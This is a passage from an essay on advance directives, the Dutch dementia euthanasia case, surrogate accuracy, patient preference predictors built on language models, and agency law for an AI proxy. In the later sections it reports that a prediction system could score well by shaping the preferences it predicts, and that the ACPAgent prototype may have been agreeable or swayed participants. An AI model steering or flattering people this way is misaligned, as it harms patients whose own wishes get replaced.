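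In *Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem* (1988), Allen Buchanan replied that damage severe enough to end one person would usually leave no person at all, rather than a new one. Margo has changed, but she has tastes, routines and a recognisable manner. If she were someone new, her children would owe her nothing as their mother, and her savings would belong to a woman who no longer existed.

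Applied to Marta's proxy, the objection would prove too much. If the woman in the care home were no longer Marta, the proxy would have lost its principal and would have no authority even to order her slippers. It is more plausible that a directive loses some of its authority as the connections weaken. But nobody has a good way to measure them, and most of the case for treating Margo is that she is happy, which matters whether or not she is the signer.

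### The Dutch coffee case

In 2016 a Dutch geriatrician ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, acting on her written directive. Euthanasia, in which a doctor ends a patient's life at her request, is a crime in the Netherlands unless the doctor meets certain criteria, including that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Since 2002, a written request has been able to replace a spoken one when the patient can no longer express her will. Buijsen's *Mutatis Mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (2022) traces the case through the five bodies that ruled on it.

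The woman was determined not to spend years in a nursing home with dementia, as her mother had. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia "when I am still somewhat competent" and no longer able to live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she revised the statement to say she wanted it "when I consider the time right", and its closing sentence referred to euthanasia "at my request".

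Over her last year at home, she told her general practitioner several times that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home, but she never asked to have it immediately. At home she often said she wanted to die, "but not now". After she moved into a nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician there to act on the directive. The geriatrician asked her several times whether she wanted to die, and she gave answers like "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet". Another doctor who saw her there thought she seemed cheerful.

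The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors, one of them a psychiatrist, and decided to go ahead. She put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her, though the husband and daughter knew. The woman drew back when the drip went in. She woke during the injection and tried to sit up, and her family held her down while the geriatrician gave the rest of the dose.

| Body | Decision | Main reason |
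|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | Criteria not met | The two versions conflicted, and the doctor should have stopped when the woman resisted |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand | The directive was ambiguous, and the doctor hadn't tried to discuss her plan with the patient |
| Central disciplinary board | Reduced to a warning | The doctor had been thorough and had consulted widely |
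| District Court, 2019 | Acquittal | The directive was a serious request, and the law didn't require the patient to confirm it |
| Supreme Court, 2020 | Upheld the acquittal and quashed the warning | Doctors may interpret a directive in the light of the patient's intentions |

The District Court thought the woman's directive would have had no purpose if she had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself. That is a reasonable guess about what she meant, but it gives little weight to a change she had made deliberately, and Buijsen notes that nobody ever found out why she made it.

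The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) set out when a doctor may follow such a directive. The patient must have specifically requested euthanasia for a time when dementia has left her unable to express her will. The doctor should consider other evidence of her intentions as well as her wording, and has reason to consult two independent doctors. Her later words or behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind. If she might behave unpredictably, the doctor may give her a sedative beforehand.

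Buijsen thinks the criminal ruling is badly flawed. He objects that the Supreme Court never mentioned fundamental rights, such as the right to life. He also argues that the law, which applies to patients who can't express their will, would cover only someone in a deep coma if read literally. A woman who says "not now" is plainly expressing something. The court's defenders could answer that she may be unable to form a will about euthanasia even though she can speak, but then much depends on the doctor's assessment of her capacity.

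### The rule since 2020

The regional review committees (RTE) revised their guidance to doctors after the ruling. Prosecutors disputed the new version (DutchNews.nl, *Public prosecutor questions new euthanasia code for doctors*, 2021). Later that year, the Dutch doctors' association dropped its advice against euthanasia for patients who can't communicate, according to DutchNews.nl.

The current version, the RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), treats a patient's objections differently depending on when she makes them. If she objects while she can still form a will about euthanasia, the doctor may treat this as withdrawing or changing the directive, and euthanasia can't go ahead. If she objects later, the objection can't revoke the directive, but it can still show that the situation she foresaw hasn't arisen. The doctor must try to communicate with her about the plan, but doesn't have to ask whether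 she now wants to live or die.

She must also be suffering unbearably at the time. The doctor has to find this in her consistent behaviour or her physical state, and can't infer it just because she is in the condition she once described as unbearable. A contented Margo would therefore not qualify. Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's report *2025 in beeld* (2026) describes a similar case. The children of a nursing-home patient with dementia were pressing her doctor to carry out her directive, saying she had never wanted to live like this. The doctor saw a woman lying comfortably in bed, and the centre's adviser supported him.

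But advance refusals of treatment are binding under Dutch law, unlike requests for euthanasia. If Margo were Dutch, her contentment could rule out euthanasia while her refusal of antibiotics remained valid. One reason for the difference is that euthanasia requires a doctor to act rather than withhold treatment. For Margo, though, either could end a life she is enjoying.

Doctors rarely end a patient's life on a directive alone. Of the 10,341 euthanasia deaths in the Netherlands in 2025, 499 involved some form of dementia, according to NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year, up 3.8%* (2026). The committees reviewed only 11 cases that year in which the patient no longer had the capacity to make the request. For *Opinions about euthanasia and advanced dementia*, researchers interviewed 51 Dutch doctors and 16 members of the public about such a case. The doctors were reluctant to proceed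 without talking to the patient, because they wanted to check that she was suffering and asking freely.

### What a proxy holding such a directive would need to know

A proxy could have been most useful in January 2015, when the woman rewrote her directive. In the new version, she made euthanasia depend on her own request, although the directive was meant for a time when she might be unable to make one. A proxy that compared the two versions could have asked her what should happen if she could no longer make that request. Her answer might have made much of the later litigation unnecessary.

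Once she had lost capacity, the proxy would have needed to give the doctor both versions, with their dates and exact wording. A summary such as "wants euthanasia if admitted to a nursing home" would have left out the phrase that the review committee and the courts disagreed about.

The date of each "not now" matters too, since under the current rules the same words can cancel a directive in one month but not in another. The review committee thought she had lost capacity at some point in her last year. A proxy couldn't have identified the day, but it could have kept a record of her remarks and of how well she seemed to be following the conversation. It should pass on her words without deciding whether "not now" was a refusal, a postponement or a comment on how she felt.

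The proxy also has to report every answer. Suppose Marta wants to live but, when confused, says yes one time in ten if asked whether she would like to die. If her family asks on ten different days and her answers are independent, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Reporting one yes without the nine noes would be misleading. Reporting only the answers that match her directive would be misleading too.

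None of this would give the proxy authority to carry out the directive. The proxy holds evidence for a doctor, who has to examine the patient and take responsibility for the decision.

### How strictly people want others to follow their directives

Dworkin's argument depends on the directive recording a settled view. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about their treatment preferences more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, and people who had taken part in advance care planning changed their preferences less.

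These results suggest that a directive is usually a fair guide to what someone would say if asked again, but that a proxy should review it with her periodically, especially if she wrote it while healthy. A directive that covers several treatments is more likely to contain an outdated preference. If each of four choices had an 80% chance of staying the same, and they changed independently, all four would stay the same only 41% of the time. The studies included only people who could answer twice, so they can't show what someone wants after she has lost capacity.

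For *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) interviewed 150 dialysis patients who still had the capacity to decide. They asked each patient whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice if doing so would be best for the patient.

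| Leeway to override the directive | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

Any single default would therefore go against many people's wishes. A proxy that followed every directive to the letter would be wrong for the 42% who wanted to give a lot of leeway or complete leeway, and one that treated directives as mere advice would be wrong for most of the others. These patients were already living with a demanding treatment, so healthy people may answer differently. Still, the study suggests that a proxy should ask how much leeway the principal wants to give when it asks for the directive. If Marta had said that her brother could override her refusal of antibiotics whenever she seemed happy, following her earlier wishes would now mean letting him do so.

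She may well want him to have that power. In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 50% of patients had discussed end-of-life care with family, compared with 6% with doctors. Patients were most comfortable with laws that let their family decide if they lost capacity.

People who know the patient still have to interpret what she does now. *How are Treatment Decisions Made about Artificial Nutrition for Individuals at Risk* reviews studies in which doctors and families often took pushing food away as a sign of what a patient wanted. Some thought it was a decision they should respect, while a smaller number saw it as a symptom of the disease. If Marta pushes away her lunch, the proxy may be able to point out that she did the same last winter when she had a sore tooth, which would be a reason to call a dentist before discussing a feeding tube.

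### An agent that stops learning

People who have tried training such a system seem to want it to stop changing when they lose capacity. *Acts of Configuration* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) reports what the 15 participants in the ACPAgent workshops said about how an agent should act for them later. All were aged 40 or over, and 13 had a close relative or friend with a life-limiting illness.

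Participants wanted the agent to change with them and help them revise their wishes while they had capacity. Once they lost it, they wanted the agent to stay as it was and to repeat or rephrase what they had already told it, without extending their views to new questions. One man said he wasn't asking the agent to make the right decision "but to make my decision". Participants also wanted the agent to withdraw once it had conveyed their wishes about care. They were open to related uses, such as help with wills, but disagreed about what counted as related. Several thought anything kept after death should serve remembrance, and one wanted it to be a separate product.

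An agent that kept learning after Marta lost capacity could drift far from her wishes, and she could no longer correct it. It might mistake her habit of agreeing with the nurses for a new enthusiasm for treatment. Freezing the record prevents this and also stops relatives from retraining the agent, by accident or on purpose, until it agrees with them.

But all 15 participants spoke as the earlier self. They had capacity and were imagining its loss, much as Margo would have been when she signed her directive. None of them could say what it is like to be content in a care home while a machine repeats one's old refusal of antibiotics. Sim and colleagues present the results as qualitative insights rather than figures that apply to people in general. The participants were also recruited through social media for their experience of serious illness, so they may be unusually keen on control.

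A proxy can do much of what the participants wanted without ignoring the patient as she is now. It can keep Marta's instructions, her reasons and the leeway she chose exactly as she left them, and start a separate, dated record of what she now says, enjoys and resists. The second record should not change the first. When she gets pneumonia, the doctor and her brother would see both the refusal she gave at 68 and the outstretched hand. If Marta left no relevant instruction, predicting what she would have chosen is a different task, and most participants didn't want the agent to attempt it.

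The two records should also carry different weight in different decisions. For dinner, clothes and company, where Marta may still have capacity, the proxy should keep learning and follow what she wants today. Her old refusal should count most if she foresaw being happy with dementia, gave her reasons, confirmed the refusal later and allowed no leeway. If she pictured only misery, her contentment is a strong reason to doubt that she meant the refusal to apply, and her doctor should lean towards giving her the tablets.

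The freeze also has to be reversible. If Marta's confusion came from the infection, she might be able to discuss antibiotics again by Thursday. If she can, the proxy should let her change anything in the record, including the refusal.

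## Predicting what a person who cannot speak would choose

Suppose Marta has a severe stroke and can't respond to anyone. Her doctors ask whether she would want a feeding tube. Her instructions cover antibiotics but not tubes, so the proxy has no directive to pass on. Her brother is her surrogate, the human who decides for someone without capacity, so he has to work out what she would have chosen.

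Marta's brother has to meet the standard of substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this standard combines a factual question with a moral claim. The question is what Marta would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity to decide. The claim is that he ought to make that decision, even if he thinks another would be better for her.

What a person would choose can conflict with their deeper values. Marta might want to live but be so afraid of needles that she would refuse a drip. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) agree with one of their critics that the right answer is then the treatment that fits her deeper values, not the refusal she would have given. This makes predictions harder to test, because researchers can record what people say they would choose but have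 no separate measure of what someone's deeper values require. Published accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with what people say.

### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In a typical study, patients who could still decide for themselves said whether they would want a particular treatment in a hypothetical illness, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios, the predictions matched the patients' answers 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy.

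A score of 68% can reflect a good deal of knowledge or none. If 70 out of 100 patients want resuscitation, a stranger who always answers "yes" will be right about those 70 and wrong about everyone who would refuse. The score also counts all errors equally, although giving Marta a tube she would have refused is very different from letting her die without one she would have accepted.

Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of how well surrogates predict wishes about care. The median accuracy was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. The highest and lowest results both came from one trial with only 14 pairs, in which all the surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description.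 Perhaps some surrogates know the patient well enough but don't picture the illness accurately.

In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over three questions about what medical treatment their partners would want, then compared their answers with the partners' own. They got an average of 1.9 right, though more than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The confident ones did somewhat better than the others, but as a group they were too confident. Meier and colleagues point out that people who think they already know may see no need to ask.

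### Predicting from people like her

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical alternative, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would ask many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and what treatment they would want in various situations. A model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. Doctors could then enter the details of a patient who had lost capacity and get the probability that the patient would want each treatment.

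The model might estimate that 72% of people like Marta would refuse the tube. That is useful if her brother knows nothing else about her views, but he can't tell from it whether she is among the other 28%.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) presents the first working version, built with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its three models predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One was trained on demographic facts, another on information a hospital would probably have on file, and the third on richer information about each person's preferences. In tests on people left out of the training data, the best model scored 70.6%, and all three predicted participants' choices better than their own partners did.

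Beating the partners is more impressive than the score. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which comes from the same European survey's Swiss data, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right that often. Partners could also answer "don't know", which could never count as a match. The question concerned resuscitation in the person's current state of health, and someone who wants it while she is fit may not want it after a stroke.

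### A model of one person

The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, would use Marta's own words. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a large language model, which means training it further, on text by or about one patient. This text could include emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. A doctor would describe the decision, and the model would write what the patient would probably choose. Nobody had tested such a system when it was proposed.

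*Patient preference predictors revisited* calls the move from population data to ever more personal data a "race for Px". Those pursuing it assume that knowing more about a person brings the prediction closer to what she wants.

Early tests have mostly used a person's answers to set questions, which are much tidier than a lifetime of emails. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients constructed from real data. GPT-4 was given a sample of each patient's choices and predicted others correctly 70.5% of the time. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the treatments differed more obviously, and a relative would probably find those choices easiest too.

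A team in Singapore is developing a P4 that works through scenarios with a person and shows her which values lie behind each suggestion. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, ACPAgent, the system from the advance care planning workshops. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, one of its developers, Choo, warns against treating this as a measure of success, since participants may have gone along with the agent, or the agent may have been agreeable.

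### A test with 12 pairs

In 2026, researchers compared human surrogates with P4-DT, a personalised model that learns from a person's answers to medical dilemmas. In a study of 12 patient–surrogate pairs, the model's predictions were right 81.7% of the time. Surrogates on their own were right 55.0% of the time, and surrogates who had seen the model's output were right 61.7% of the time.

These percentages would fit 60 predictions, or five for each pair, with 49 correct for the model, 33 for the surrogates alone and 37 for the surrogates with help. On those counts, if the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 89% for the model and from 42% to 67% for the unaided surrogates. The model probably predicted these patients' answers better than the surrogates did. But five answers from one person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger,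 and 12 patients are too few to represent patients generally. The surrogates also did worse than the 68% in the 2006 review. Either the questions were unusually hard or these relatives were unusually poor at predicting, so the gap might have been smaller with a different group.

Seeing the model's output helped surrogates surprisingly little. Copying it every time would have raised their score by 26.7 points, to 81.7%, but they gained only 6.7 points. That is about what they would have gained by following the model in a random quarter of cases and their own judgement in the rest. When their final answer differed from the model's, the model was right more often than they were. They may have distrusted it, or felt that knowing someone for 40 years should count for more than a questionnaire. Some may have answered a different question, such as what they could bear to decide.

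This matters because P4's supporters want it to advise relatives, not replace them. If relatives disregard most of the advice, the tool's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of their decisions. A surrogate may still be right to overrule the model, for example after learning that the patient changed her mind last week. A study this small can't show how often such knowledge justifies overruling it.

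All the patients could still answer for themselves, because the researchers needed their answers to score the predictions. The study therefore shows how well a model predicts what a capable person says about an imagined illness, while Marta's brother needs to know what she would say about a real one. Earp and colleagues accept that no method can remove this gap, because the patient can no longer confirm the answer. They suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would predict these people's choices from older data alone, then compare the predictions with what they say shortly before losing capacity, and again if they recover. Even then, a stroke may change how someone sees things.

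### Whether a model of someone's text can predict her choices

Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, doubts that the approach can work. According to the 2024 proposal, language models are built for prediction, so with good enough data they should be able to predict medical preferences too. Sharadin answers that climate models are also built for prediction, but nobody would expect them to predict medical preferences. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, which is a different task from predicting a choice. The model's answers can also change with the politeness or punctuation of the question, so Marta's brother could turn a "yes" into a "no" by rewording his request.

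Earp and colleagues reply that wording sways people too, and that combining answers to several versions of a question can reduce the problem. They think experiments should settle the rest. That is fair, and the experiments outside medicine are already much larger.

In a well-known 2024 study, Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 people for about two hours each, on topics from childhood memories to immigration policy. A language model then used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to a long-running American survey of attitudes. Its predictions matched people's answers about 85% as often as people gave the same answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

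The 85% figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the copies were right 68% of the time, the same as the surrogates' score in the 2006 review. Both sides of the debate about P4 have blurred the difference between relative and actual accuracy. Earp and colleagues suggest that accuracy of around 85% would be much better than most surrogates manage, while Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, takes a similar figure to mean that the copies were correct 84% of the time. Adjusting for people's inconsistency is reasonable, but surrogates' scores should then be adjusted in the same way.

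*Twin-2K-500* (2025) built digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins were 71.72% accurate, which was 87.67% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. More than a dozen variations of the method produced similar scores.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) then used the same data to test how much of this accuracy depended on knowing the person. It compared twins that had someone's complete record with a model that had no information about her. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, so even random answers score well. The last column shows where each method's score falls between random and perfect.

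| What the model knew | Accuracy | Distance from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0% |
| No personal information | 73.4% | 28% |
| The person's full record | 74.8% | 32% |

Hundreds of personal answers added 1.4 points and did not significantly improve on demographic facts alone. The digital twins' answers also varied less than real people's do. Their predictions drew mostly on general knowledge of people, even when they appeared to reflect knowledge of the individual.

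Personal data can help more when they closely resemble the question. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), twins that had seen a person's earlier ratings of messages predicted her later ratings better than ordinary language models or conventional statistical ones. But in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), seeing 20 of a person's own choices between hypothetical patients hardly improved language models' predictions of her other choices. Small neural networks trained on the same 20 choices reached 82.4% accuracy, so the examples contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it.

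These results make P4-DT's score more believable, because P4-DT was trained on answers to medical dilemmas and then predicted more of them. They make it less believable that a P4 trained on old emails would predict such answers well. Marta's proxy mostly has data on her groceries, letters and charitable giving.

### Quoting her instead of imitating her

Marchegiani argues that a P4 fails even if the technology improves. If Marta's records show what she would want, her brother should read them, and the P4 is unnecessary. If they don't, the P4 fills the gap with patterns from other people, which doesn't help him and may mislead him, since the answer will sound as personal as one based on her records.

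Her main example is Alice, who is paralysed and brain-damaged after a car crash and has no directive. In one version, Alice had told a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being in such a state. A P4 might well reproduce this view, but it would lose the date, the listener and the thoughtful conversation around it. In another version, Alice spent most of her life in a church that forbids withdrawing life support. She had recently confided her doubts to a friend, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. A fine-tuned model would tend to repeat the older view because it appears more often in her messages.

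Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead, called the Patient Preference Retriever. It finds passages in the patient's records that are relevant to the decision and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The patient's relatives and doctors then judge what the passages mean. If the records contain nothing relevant, the tool can return no results, which a P4 can't easily do.

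The first half of the dilemma is weaker, because pieces of evidence can together settle a question that none of them settles alone. In the kidney study, none of the 20 choices shows by itself what the person would do next, yet a model fitted to them could find a pattern that predicted it fairly well. A relative reading the choices one by one might miss that pattern. So a P4 could in principle be necessary even when the data are good. The second half is stronger, and the small gain from full records in the twin studies supports it.

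A search for remarks about feeding tubes can reveal an affair or a friend's diagnosis that Marta never meant her brother to know about. Marchegiani suggests having someone bound by confidentiality check the results first. A search can also miss a relevant passage that shares no words with the question, as the tests of stale preferences showed.

The proxy could use both methods, showing Marta's brother the passages and, separately, a prediction. It could also rerun the prediction without her records. If the model puts the chance that she would refuse at 70% with her records and 69% without them, he should know that her own words barely affected the prediction.

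### What an old record can show about a new choice

Suppose the search finds a letter Marta wrote nine years ago, after visiting a friend who had a feeding tube and had been unconscious for months. "Never let them do that to me," she wrote. But Marta's doctors think she may swallow again within three weeks, so her own tube might be temporary. The letter shows how she reacted to one woman's situation. Whether it applies now depends on what upset her, which may have been the months of unconsciousness rather than the tube.

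Her brother can learn from other records what she valued, but not how she would rank those values. She often wrote that she didn't want to be a burden, and also that she would put up with a lot for another spring in her garden. While she was healthy, she never had to choose between the two. A model can estimate how people with both views usually choose, but that estimate largely reflects their ranking rather than hers.

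Several of P4's critics also point out that social media posts present the version of a person that she wants others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that advance care planning has the same weakness, since a patient may stress her faith or her family because her daughter is in the room. They would let people choose in advance which of their records a predictor may use. Marta could exclude her public posts and include her letters, though this would take forethought that most people without a directive haven't shown.

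Marta may also have had no settled preference. If she would have accepted the tube on seven days out of ten and refused it on the other three, no predictor could match her answer more than 70% of the time, however much information it had. The most accurate report would be that she was undecided. A system that always produces one confident sentence in her style would hide this from her brother when he most needs to know it.

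### Predictions, reasons and respect

Sharadin objects to the population-level predictor because it treats Marta as a member of a group. He compares it to sentencing an offender based on how often people of his race reoffend. He argues that even accurate statistics are the wrong kind of reason for deciding what happens to a particular person. P4 would draw on Marta's own words, and its supporters designed it that way partly to avoid this objection.

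Others think a patient's words aren't enough without her reasons. Starke and Jox, who later worked on the Swiss predictor, argued that respecting a patient means applying the reasoning behind her preferences, which takes long personal acquaintance. Earp and colleagues reply that if a grandfather wouldn't want treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, knowing this helps his family even if they never learn why. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for humans to check, such as an old email in which a patient wrote that he wouldn't want to be kept alive like his friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke.

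The answer works if the grandfather's preference is clear and his present condition fits it. If his condition is new, his family needs to know the reason for his preference to extend it, as with Marta's letter. The explanation a P4 gives may also not be what produced its prediction. Marchegiani notes that nobody can yet reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output to specific passages in its training data. Marta's brother can check that an email exists and what it says, but not whether the model relied on it.

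The philosopher Marco Annoni's deeper objection is that autonomy includes taking part in a decision, so arriving at the outcome a patient would have picked isn't enough. He counts only preferences she expressed through an act of self-determination, such as signing a directive. A remark to a friend may reveal an attitude, but she didn't make it to decide anything. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) accept that autonomy is partly about the process, but reply that a P4 still connects treatment to the values the patient held when she could decide.

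Both points seem right. Marta's brother can try to give her what she would have wanted, and a prediction based on good evidence can help him do that. But he can carry out her decision only if she made one, and a prediction can't substitute for it.

### When the prediction changes the person

Sharadin's moral objection to P4 is that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions can improve either by learning more about people's preferences or by making those preferences easier to predict. He compares P4 to the algorithms that recommend videos, where the second method does limited harm. In decisions about life support, it could do irreversible harm.

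The system could influence Marta's preferences while she is well and training it herself. It can no longer do so after her stroke, and a model trained once on old letters cannot change their author. Asia Research News reports that in about 12% of cases, ACPAgent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then accepted its reasoning. Some of these participants may have thought harder and reached a better view. Others may have adopted the agent's position along with its wording, and the system would then score well at predicting a preference it had supplied.

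Earp and colleagues discuss an attractive proposal by Ballantyne and Style that carries the same risk. A P4 could draft an advance directive while Marta is well, and she could correct and approve it. Her approval would turn the P4's guess into her own decision, which answers Annoni's objection. But people tend to keep a default, so she should answer the important questions before she sees the draft, and the proxy should keep her first answers as well as the version she signed.

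Sharadin would rather have people write advance directives themselves, and would make one a condition of publicly subsidised care, except in emergencies. Earp and colleagues say that decades of campaigns to promote them have achieved little, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning made treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Requiring directives might produce more of them without making them better, since someone who fills in a form in order to see a dermatologist may not think carefully about whether they would want a feeding tube.

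### Whether accuracy can give a proxy authority

Some of P4's critics ask how accurate it must be before doctors rely on it. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a tool used to challenge surrogates or settle disputes between them should clearly outperform them. Earp and colleagues think that a tool no better than a relative could still help, for instance when the patient has no relatives. Both are plausible standards for evidence, but neither explains why a prediction would entitle anyone to act.

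As with any other permission, predicting consent to treatment is not the same as having it. Raising the proxy's accuracy from 68% to 82%, or to 100%, gives her brother a better reason to believe that she would refuse the tube, but it doesn't make the proxy's output her refusal.

The prediction's authority has to come from somewhere else, and Marta could have provided some of it through an instruction, though how much of this a court would recognise is a separate matter. While she had capacity, she could have asked that her brother see the prediction but decide for himself, or that the prediction settle the matter if he and the doctor disagreed. Before giving either instruction, she would need to know how the system had performed on similar questions, and that relatives in the one direct comparison mostly didn't follow its predictions.

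She left no such instruction, so the proxy should treat its prediction as one piece of evidence. It can give her brother the letter about her friend, the remarks about her garden, and its estimate of what she would choose, and explain how much that estimate relies on other people's choices. If the doctors expect her to swallow again within weeks, he might agree to a feeding tube for a month and then reconsider, or ask her if she wakes.

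## When authority to act for someone ends in law

While Marta's brother decides about the feeding tube, her proxy is still paying her bills and ordering groceries for an empty flat. She gave it permission when she was well. Agency law, which determines when one person's acts bind another, has fairly exact rules about when such permission ends. Courts developed those rules for human agents, so this section begins with an invented human assistant, Paul, who does everything for Marta that her proxy does.

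### Actual and apparent authority

American courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarises the case law but isn't binding. Under its definition, Paul has actual authority to take an action if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what Marta has told or shown him that she wants him to take it. If she has asked him to book her hotels, he has actual authority to book one.

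Paul has apparent authority to act for Marta if a hotel reasonably believes he may do so because of something she said or did. Suppose she tells the hotel that Paul handles her bookings, and later tells him privately not to spend more than $500. If he books a $700 stay, he exceeds his actual authority, but the booking still binds her because the hotel did not know about the limit. Her complaint is against Paul, who had a duty to stay within his authority. If the hotel had only Paul's word that he worked for her, he would have no apparent authority.

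In law, evidence of what Marta wants can end Paul's authority to act for her, though it can't create that authority. His actual authority ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that she would no longer agree to what he is doing. If he reads in her letters that she has given up meat, he should stop ordering chicken, even though she never told him to.

A power of attorney is a document authorising someone, the agent, to act for another person, the principal. Under Utah law, the agent can use this power however long ago the principal signed the document, unless the document says otherwise. A ten-year-old permission can therefore be legally valid even if the principal's preferences have since changed. If Marta wants the permission to lapse, she has to include an expiry date.

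### Revocation and loss of capacity

Marta can revoke Paul's authority even if she has agreed not to. She can do so by telling him, and the revocation takes effect once he has notice of it. If she asks him to lift the $300 spending limit she set to bind herself, he can resign, but if he stays, he has a duty to follow her lawful instructions. Agency law would therefore give the limit little force if Marta were mentally capable and insisted on lifting it.

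A principal can still be liable for what her agent does after she dismisses him. If she dismisses Paul on Monday and he orders wine on Tuesday from a merchant who has taken his orders for years, she may have to pay. His apparent authority lasts until the merchant can no longer reasonably believe that he works for her. The same can happen with a dismissed AI proxy whose access token still works.

If Marta loses the capacity to do something herself, Paul loses his authority to do it for her. Like the medical test of capacity, this rule applies to each kind of act separately. But Paul loses that authority only when he has notice that her loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found that she lacks capacity, so he can go on paying the gas bill if an infection confuses her for three days. The previous Restatement was stricter. According to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes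 Mentally Incapacitated?*, it generally treated incapacity like death for as long as the incapacity lasted, and death, with some exceptions, ended an agent's authority even if he had no notice of it.

Even under the newer rule, an ordinary agent loses his authority when Marta most needs someone to act for her. A durable power of attorney solves this because it survives the principal's loss of capacity. In Utah, incapacity ends only a non-durable power of attorney, while death ends both kinds (Counsel Stack, *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*).

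If Marta had signed a durable power of attorney naming her brother, he could pay her bills after the stroke and might use the proxy to do it. He would need to check that the document let him delegate the work. The proxy would then work under his supervision instead of relying on permissions she could no longer review. His power would end when she died, and her executor, the person who administers her estate, would take over.

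### Death with and without notice

Under the older common-law rule, an agent's authority ended the moment the principal died, whether or not anyone knew of the death. In 1889 New York's highest court applied the rule to a man named Bridgman, who owed Paul Weber money on a mortgage. Weber had gone abroad and left an agent, Hartwig, with a power of attorney. After Weber died, Bridgman paid Hartwig about $2,071 to clear the mortgage. Weber's widow knew nothing about the payment and later sued.

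In *Weber v. Bridgman*, Danforth held that the payment did not bind Weber's estate, even though Bridgman hadn't known Weber was dead. "There can be no agent where there is no principal," he wrote. People who dealt with an agent took the risk that the principal had died. Danforth also cited a Vermont case in which a bank paid a customer's agent without knowing the customer had died, and the customer's estate recovered the money.

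The judgment stated a broader rule than was needed to decide the case. Hartwig knew that Weber was dead, and Danforth thought Bridgman could have found out by asking. Danforth pointed out that even the more lenient rule then followed in Pennsylvania would not have helped Bridgman, because it protected only acts by agents who did not know of the death.

Under section 3.07 of the current Restatement, death still ends actual authority, but the termination takes effect only when the agent has notice of the death. It also takes effect against anyone the agent deals with once that person has notice. Notice is broader than knowledge because it includes facts that someone has reason to know. If Paul ignored a black-bordered envelope on Marta's doormat, he might have notice of the death without knowing about it.

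California's rule depends more on the other party's knowledge and good faith. Under section 2356 of its Civil Code, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, an agency ends when the principal revokes it, dies or loses the capacity to contract. But a transaction with the agent still binds the principal and her heirs if the other party acted in good faith and without actual knowledge of that event. Bridgman would have had a much better case in California today, although Weber's estate could still have argued that he had not acted in good faith.

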